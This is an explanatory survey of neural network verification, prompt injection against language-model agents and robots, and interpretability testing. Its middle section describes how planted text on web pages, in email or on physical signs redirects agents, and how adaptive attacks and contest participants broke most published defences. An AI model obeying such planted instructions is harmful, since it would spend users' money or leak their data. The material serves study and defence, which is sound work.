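VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation, so it can include much larger ones. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound.

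| Benchmark | Network | Checks | Largest share that one tool settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 19 layers | 200 | 89% |
| YOLO, simplified object detector | Much smaller than the original | 72 | 92% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | 200 | 100%, but 61.5% for the next best tool |

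These shares do not apply to typical inputs, because several benchmarks exclude easy cases. Time limits were also short, for example 100 seconds per check for TinyImageNet. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGG16 checks let only a single pixel change.

The 100% for vision transformers is suspect. It came from ACT, the tool that finished tenth overall, and the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. On the main set of benchmarks, the organisers counted 10 incorrect results from ACT, 94 from NeuralSAT and one from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Rounding errors are one possible cause, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's arithmetic did not guarantee correct results either. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that another program can check.

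Ladner and colleagues also describe 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable. Even with 1,000 seconds per check, 5% timed out. One classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify a correct answer for only 66.0% when every colour value could change by 2/255. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was much less accurate. It labelled 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and correct answers were certified for 35.5%.

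### Randomised smoothing

OpenVLA has about fifty times as many parameters as VGG16. Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative that works at any size, because it needs only a network's outputs. The user adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier f on all of them and takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the most common value of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

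Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. Suppose f gives the winning answer with probability p_A, which is above one half. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap, so this probability cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The answer therefore stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

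R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

If the runner-up has probability at most p_B, a more general formula is R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the user estimates a lower limit by sampling. With colour values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, if 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the rule of three puts p_A above 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives R ≈ 0.69. If 100,000 copies all give the same answer, R rises only to about 1.0.

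Both radii are too small to cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and gives ‖δ‖ = √3 ≈ 1.73. An adversarial patch alters thousands of pixels. Sampling is also slow for a robot. At 6 Hz, 1,000 sequential runs of OpenVLA would take nearly three minutes per decision. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f itself, and only to one decision at a time.

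### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in X. One VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots considers camera movements of around 10 micrometres. A proof for movements that small is no evidence about the camera tests in LIBERO-Plus, which move the camera up to twice as far from the scene.

For many important properties, nobody can write down X. To prove that a car brakes whenever a pedestrian is present, an engineer would need a formula that separates images with pedestrians from all others. No simple condition on pixels does this, and a classifier that did would also need verification.

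A partial solution is to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator network turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variation in the surroundings into an image. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but it does not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator cannot produce snow.

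Closed-loop proofs also depend on the equations of motion. Bak and Tran's limited proof assumes that the intruder never turns, though a real one might. A proof about a drone with new motors may not hold once the motors wear, even though the network is unchanged.

### From networks to language models

Variations of a text are harder to enclose in a set than variations of an image, because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The number of variants also grows quickly with length: a 20-word sentence with five acceptable forms of each word has about 95 trillion versions.

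VNN-COMP's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows what verifiers can currently handle. It has two classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The designers changed characters and words and had another language model rephrase sentences. They drew the smallest box around the resulting points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

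The two best tools settled all 1,080 checks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,200 parameters. The proofs don't cover the language model that turns sentences into the networks' numerical inputs, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box of inputs checked. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces.

Research on verifying larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on verifying GPT models, *ZonoGPT*, but none of the benchmarks they describe involves a model that writes text. Even a proof that synonyms never change an agent's action would not cover prompt injection, where the attacker adds new instructions instead of rewording old ones. "The answer is harmless" is also at least as hard to define formally as "a pedestrian is present".

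Proofs about the software around the model look more usable. Suppose an agent can read files, search the web and send email, and its harness blocks all email once the agent has opened a confidential file. The harness only needs to record whether the agent has opened such a file, and no tool call can reset that record. The agent therefore cannot email the contents of a confidential file, whatever the model outputs and however many calls it makes. This is an invariant, like the one for the car, and proving it requires no access to the model's weights.

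The same limits apply here. The agent could still put the file's contents into a web search, because the property covers only email. The proof also fails in practice if a confidential file is unmarked or a supposedly read-only tool can send data. These are errors in the model of the environment, like wrong equations of motion. The rule may also block useful work, such as emailing a harmless summary.

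Robots can use the same method. A limiter between a VLA model and the motors can cap an arm's speed for every possible output of the policy, so engineers can verify the limiter without verifying the policy's billions of parameters. A speed cap would not stop a slow arm from pouring boiling water over someone. The case for such proofs is based on how the software works rather than on a count of failures in use. The proofs are strongest where developers can state the forbidden action exactly and put a check on every route to it.

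## Adversarial instructions to language model agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the ingredients of a pancake recipe from a web page into a shopping list. The page's owner has inserted a line between two cooking steps telling AI assistants to also add a certain brand of syrup. If the agent adds the syrup, the owner has carried out a prompt injection.

The owner doesn't need to disguise the sentence, because the user sees only the finished list and probably never opens the page. The harm depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only edit the list, the user ends up with an unwanted item on it. If it can place orders, it would spend the user's money, and if it can read and send email, a similar sentence might make it forward private messages.

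Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises a report by the security organisation OWASP, traces prompt injection to how language models take in text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page the agent reads reach the model as one stream of tokens, and developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Researchers call an injection indirect if it arrives through a web page or an email, and direct if the user types it, usually to override the developer's rules.

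### What carries over from attacks on images

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat prompt injection as another case of the problem that researchers had already studied for a decade with images. The attacker again looks for the worst input, which one can write as

max over s in S of P(agent carries out g | it reads s)

where s is the attacker's text, g is the action the attacker wants and S is the set of texts the attacker could place. Testers still have to state what the attacker can see, change and repeat, and they still need adaptive attacks to judge a defence. Other parts of the threat model need rebuilding.

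| | Image attack | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change | A small change to every pixel, or a patch of limited size | Where the attacker can write, and how much; any wording is possible |
| Who might notice | A person looking at the image or the scene | A user reading the agent's final answer |
| Success | A wrong output or a failed task | An action that the attacker chose |
| What determines the harm | The machine's movements | The agent's tools, data and permissions |

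Gradient attacks break most image defences with little computation. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable against language models, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and they note that skilled people routinely do better than automated attacks. A failed gradient search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an agent than for an image classifier.

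### Utility and attack success

Many tests use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case combines a user task, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark inserts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether the agent sent a message, so the score does not depend on a language model's judgement.

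Testers then compute three rates:

benign utility = user tasks completed / user tasks, with no attack present

utility under attack = cases where the agent completes the user task and does nothing for the attacker / all cases

attack success rate = cases where the agent achieves the attacker's goal / all cases

Suppose that in 100 attacks an agent does the user's work correctly in 60, obeys the attacker in 10 and gives up in 30. Its utility under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 10%. An agent that gave up in all 100 cases would reduce the attack success rate to 0%, but it would also complete none of the user's work.

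An agent can also lower its attack success rate by ignoring every instruction in the material it reads. That would make it less useful in ordinary work, where a programmer may want it to follow the setup notes in a code repository. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent has to distinguish these from malicious ones.

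### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. In their search attack, a language model proposed wordings, and they scored these against the defended system and started the next round from the best. They also ran an online contest with over 500 participants.

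The original papers mostly reported near-zero success rates for the attacks they tested. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against these defenses.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
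|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |
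| MELON | A second run with a different request exposes tool calls that come from the untrusted text | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows do not rank the defences. Attackers had ample computing power and, for the classifiers, saw confidence scores that an outside attacker might not get. The results are strong evidence against the claims of near-perfect protection, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. MELON's two figures give some idea of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence.

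In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as a human success if any one contestant broke it. Even so, a developer who ran only the automated search would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses. Similarly, the defended versions of KataGo beat the old attack but lost to new ones.

### Public competitions

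*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, with an overall rate of 12.7%. However, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, so the published rates must have a different denominator or be averaged differently.

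An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

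The contest covered 13 models and 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a given harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

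Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the attempts include clumsy ones by beginners, and participants could not continue an attack after the agent replied, both of which tend to lower the rates.

The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model's good score against attacks collected from weak models is therefore little evidence that it is robust.

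### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, can also be applied to an attacker. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker had a 1% success rate, and describes this as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

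Developers publish results for repeated attempts in system cards, the testing documents they release with new models. The table compares some of these results with the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

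| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

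The formula is too high in every row, and the likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has its own success probability pᵢ, the average over N scenarios is

(1/N)·Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

which can never exceed the simple formula with the average p. Suppose one scenario in ten gives way 10% of the time and the other nine never do. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 10% of scenarios instead of 63%. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore offer very different protection against a persistent attacker.

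An attacker who studies each failure raises the probability of success with every attempt, and an attack that works once may also work in other scenarios or on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that succeeded, with minor edits, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. After participants discovered such templates, successful attacks on two models rose sharply.

A single web page can also reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying its adversarial instructions, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one agent is hijacked. If all the agents run the same model and react identically, there is a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 are hijacked and a 99.8% chance that none are.

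SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The article adds that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations.

### System card results

One model's scores can differ widely between tests. On the indirect injection benchmark, 0.5% of single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when the model acted as a browser agent, 31.5% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a screen, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of success even with safeguards on.

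The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in similar scenarios is about 2.3%. This bound does not apply to new attack techniques, because the tested scenarios do not represent them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use benchmarks by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, and report the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. The OpenAI figures below are from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

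| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns with different scores, probably because the companies used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model. Scaling Astra's 8.5% by the ratio of Sol's scores would give about 6%, still above Opus 5's score, but the ratio may differ between the two models. OpenAI's benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks collected in earlier contests, so its 15 attempts do not come from an attacker who adapts to Astra.

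OpenAI's internal test shows a larger improvement than Gray Swan's external benchmark. The average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of about 18, compared with a factor of three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests measure different things, since one counts single attempts and the other counts 15. But OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the internal test, so some of the larger gain may come from familiarity with that attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

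### Signs that redirect robots

An adversarial patch has to disrupt a network's image processing from many angles. If a robot's planner is a vision-language model, an attacker can instead put up a written sign, and people already design signs to be legible from many angles.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) tested 20 attack texts on a robot sorting task, using three arrangements of the scene and three wordings of the user's command. The texts included signs that redefined the task and signs that claimed authority. Across 5,670 trials, attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Because there were only 20 texts, the results are weaker evidence about signs in general than one would expect from the number of trials.

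Qwen's low rate is surprising, because a larger model from the same family was the easiest target when Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks. The results don't conflict, since the model sizes and tasks differ, but a model's resistance to malicious email may poorly predict its resistance to signs. A model could also score well on signs because it has trouble reading them.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) isolates the language model's response to an attacker's text by adding the text directly to the list of things the robot observes. The paper treats its success rates as upper bounds because a real camera would misread some signs. None of these experiments tests speech, but a robot that transcribes everything it hears would presumably pass a stranger's words to its planner in the same way.

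Attackers usually cannot test an attack repeatedly on somebody else's robot. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated probing may be costly or raise suspicion, and its method instead selects the text in advance and searches for a good place to put it. Single-attempt success rates are therefore more relevant for robots than for web agents. However, one sign can still give the attacker several attempts, because it stays on the wall and the robot may read it again every time it plans.

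Samarakoon and Muthugala report that simple defences greatly reduce the risk, with trade-offs between them. A robot that ignores all writing is immune to malicious signs, but it can't sort parcels by their labels or heed a wet-floor notice.

### Training against injections

Developers also use adversarial training against prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which the variety of attacks mattered more than their number. Researchers used two automated attack tools on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

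The copy trained on more attacks did worse. Its highest failure rate was 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks), against 27.5% (11 of 40) for the other copy, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to +41 points. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the larger collection added mostly repetition. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other setups.

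The same researchers built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. On 40 tasks where simple attacks had worked against the original model, attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of them. The trained model completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%). This difference is too small to show an improvement, but it suggests that training did not make the agent noticeably less useful.

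PIPETTE held up better against adaptive attacks than the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. This fits their observation that, for images, adversarial training has given meaningful protection only when new attacks are generated during training. It is unclear how well PIPETTE would hold up against hundreds of people trying to win a cash prize.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

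Other defences restrict what the agent can do once an injection has succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after a single injection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions.

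The recipe agent reads untrusted pages but has no access to private data, so it complies with the rule. It would still comply if its owner let it read email, but not if it could also send email without approval.

The rule is easy to apply but misses some attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, security researcher Ariel Fogel points to attacks that need only two of the properties. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files can do damage without leaking anything. Lists of approved commands can also be bypassed. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers attach their own code to approved commands, which then ran automatically.

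A more thorough design separates reading from acting. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, one model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL puts a fixed set of rules outside the model to decide whether each proposed action may go ahead. Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data. In a simple version, trusted data has the label 0 and untrusted data 1, and anything computed from several inputs gets

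label(output) = max(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. If the harness refuses to send email to an address with label 1, an attacker cannot choose the recipient through text on a web page, however many times they try.

The rule interferes with many useful tasks because they require untrusted text to influence actions. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to everyone named in a new message, the message has to determine the recipients, and the rule would block the reply or require approval each time. SC Media reports that pilot projects have failed because developers restricted agents so heavily that the agents were no longer useful. It also found that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern.

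Separation also fails to stop some injections. In the recipe example, the model that reads the page could include the syrup in the list of ingredients it has to return. The harness can stop the agent from ordering groceries or sending email, but it cannot detect that the syrup doesn't belong, because the list is supposed to depend on the page. Keeping the syrup off the list still depends on how well the reading model resists the instruction.

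## Explanations of control policies and how they are tested

Researchers can measure a policy's robustness by attack success rate or certified radius, but they have no comparable measure of its interpretability. They can only measure whether a particular explanation of the policy is true and whether it is useful.

Suppose a drone lands correctly in all 1,000 test gardens, and an engineer explains this by saying that it looks for the marking on the pad. The explanation is true if the landing spot depends on the marking and not on the lawn. It is useful if it helps someone predict or prevent a failure, for example on a pad with a worn marking. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

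### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for its influence on the network's output. In the simplest version, the score is the size of a gradient,

sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the pixel's value and y is the output, such as a steering angle. If the high-scoring pixels cover a pedestrian, it is tempting to conclude that the car turned because of the pedestrian.

A saliency map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. An edge detector, for example, outlines a pedestrian without using the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new explanation. In a deep network, they start by randomising the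 last layer and work back towards the input, comparing the map with the original after each step. In a second test, they train the network on random labels, so that it learns nothing it can apply to new images.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried fully passed both tests. Most of the others still drew a sensible-looking map for a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels and could do no better than guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that when the weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot, while those from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation, stayed much the same.

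Later researchers turned the comparison into a number. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) uses

score = −(1/N)·Σ_X (1/L)·Σᵢ SSIM(M(X), Mᵢ(X))

where M(X) is the original map for input X, Mᵢ(X) is the map after randomising layer i, N is the number of inputs and L the number of layers. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images, so a score near −1 means that the map hardly depends on the weights. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) adds a pass mark. A method passes if its maps before and after randomisation are less alike than its maps for two unrelated images.

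By that standard, guided backpropagation passed on chest X-rays, although it had failed on ordinary photographs. The two results need not conflict, because the networks, images and pass marks all differed, but they suggest that a pass or fail applies only to one method on one kind of data. *Don't Get Me Wrong* cites a 2021 analysis in which Yona and Greenfeld reached a similar conclusion about the test. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

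Passing is also only a minimum requirement. A method that printed random dots would pass, since its maps would never resemble each other.

In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested an explanation of how agents play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks holes in a wall of bricks. Saliency maps had encouraged the view that agents deliberately aim for tunnels through the wall. When the researchers mirrored the scene, the highlighting around the tunnel did not mirror with it, which is hard to reconcile with a general understanding of tunnels. They had to change the game to discover this, because the original map was consistent with agents either having or lacking that understanding.

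### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, a network can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in 2019 and gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so in recordings of their driving the light predicts the next action almost perfectly. A network trained on these recordings may learn to brake whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network may never start braking. Hiding the dashboard from the network can therefore improve its driving, even though this removes information.

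An offline test would not find the fault, because the light predicts braking just as well in held-out recordings. A saliency map might highlight the light, but switching the light on when the road is clear would show whether it makes the car brake. The remedy de Haan and colleagues proposed also relies on intervention. It tests policies that use different sets of cues, either by running them in the environment or by asking the expert, and keeps the set that works.

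### Probes

A linear probe predicts a property from a network's activations h as wᵀh + b, where researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. High accuracy may mean that the network represents the property, or that the probe has learned to work it out from other information.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate these causes. Suppose a robot handles ten objects, and a probe can tell from the activations whether the current object is breakable with 98% accuracy. For the control task, a researcher flips a coin for each object and trains a new probe to predict heads or tails. The network cannot represent the result of the coin flips, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each object and memorising its label. If it reaches 95%, then

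selectivity = 98% − 95% = 3 percentage points

and the first probe is weak evidence that the network represents breakability.

Even a selective probe does not show that the policy uses the decoded information. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLA models and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, over more than 420,000 rollouts. In every VLA model, a probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The high accuracy is also unsurprising, since an empty prompt is easy to tell apart from a full instruction.

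To test use, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations,

h ← h − (wᵀh/‖w‖²)·w

and run the policy again. Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the robot's actions with an R² of 97% to 98%. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for.) After the removal, linear probes could no longer read the actions and the rollouts failed, so the policy appears to rely on those directions. Removing equally many random directions would be a useful control, because a policy might fail after any damage of that size.

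### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes directly, by copying activations from one run into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, use a clean run with the correct instruction and a corrupted run with an altered one. They rerun the corrupted input, replace the activations a at layer ℓ with those from the clean run, and measure

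effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with a_clean at layer ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

where M is the error of the predicted action against a recorded demonstration. A large effect means that the layer carries information that matters to the output.

Grant and colleagues used a form of patching to find where π0.5 stores its goal. They first computed a single direction by comparing activations from runs with the real instruction and runs with filler words. Then, in scenes where the robot could do several tasks, they replaced the instruction with filler and added this direction to the activations at the instruction's position in an early layer of the vision-language model.

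| Condition | π0.5 completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This is good evidence that the direction encodes the goal. The edit comes early in the network, so the remaining layers still had to locate the object and compute the movement. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5. They failed on OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 8 of 30 runs with the edit and 6 of 30 with filler alone.

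Patching is slow because each layer needs its own extra run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt)ᵀ · ∇M

where the gradient ∇M comes from the corrupted run. The formula assumes that M changes in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose M = ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 in the corrupted run and a = 3 in the clean one. The true effect is 2. At a = 0 the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so the estimate is 0.

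Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching with real patching on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 recorded time steps from LIBERO's long tasks. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as swapping "left" and "right", naming an absent object or deleting the text. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the worst cases, which involved directions, attribution patching estimated effects of at most 0.0013 at four layers of π0.5, while real patching found strongly negative effects.

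An engineer who used only the approximate method on π0.5 would have picked the wrong layers for directional words and had no warning. Checking some layers with real patching first would reveal the problem, as it did here. With only two models, it is unclear which feature of π0.5 makes the approximation fail.

Wulff and Cangelosi also found that naming an absent object changed the internal computation of both models less than swapping directions did. They measured error against the original demonstration, in which the robot follows the original instruction. If the instruction is changed to "right", a policy that obeys it will move away from the demonstration and get a higher error. The experiment therefore shows that directional words influence the action, but not that the models understand them. The researchers ran no rollouts, so it is unknown which of these effects would change whether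 a task succeeds.

### Replaying one task's activations in another

The main experiment by Grant and colleagues extends patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while it did task A in scene A. Then they placed the policy in scene B, told it to do task B, and at every time step t overwrote its activations at chosen layers with the recorded ones:

H(B, t) ← H(A, t)

If the recorded activations mean something like "pick up the cup", the policy should look for a cup in scene B. If they encode a movement, the arm should repeat its path from task A, whatever is in front of it.

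To score the result, they compared each injected action with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks. The cosine of two actions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At each step,

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A positive Δ means that the movement looks more like task A. Steps where Δ is within 0.05 of zero fall in a tie band, because both tasks would move the arm in nearly the same direction. The override rate leaves these out:

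override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

| Model | Override rate, ties excluded | Ties included | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% or 52.8%, depending on the measure | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%, on a different measure | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Ties barely matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of steps. For X-VLA they make up 60%, so its 99.8% figure applies only to the other 40% of steps.

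The contrast between π0.5 and SmolVLA is smaller than it looks. Grant and colleagues injected only into π0.5's action expert, the part of the network that generates movements. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages the results of injecting into its action expert (78.6%) and into its vision-language model (25.6%). The software also let them overwrite only part of each SmolVLA layer's output. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts exchange information at alternate layers, but this weaker intervention could also explain some of it.

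Injecting a random direction of the same size at the same layers of π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The effect therefore depends on what the activations contain, not merely on disturbing the network. However, injecting the recorded steps in a shuffled order still gave an override rate of 87% in one test. A robot that performs the steps of a task in random order is not doing the task, so a high override rate shows only that the arm tends to move in the directions that task A requires.

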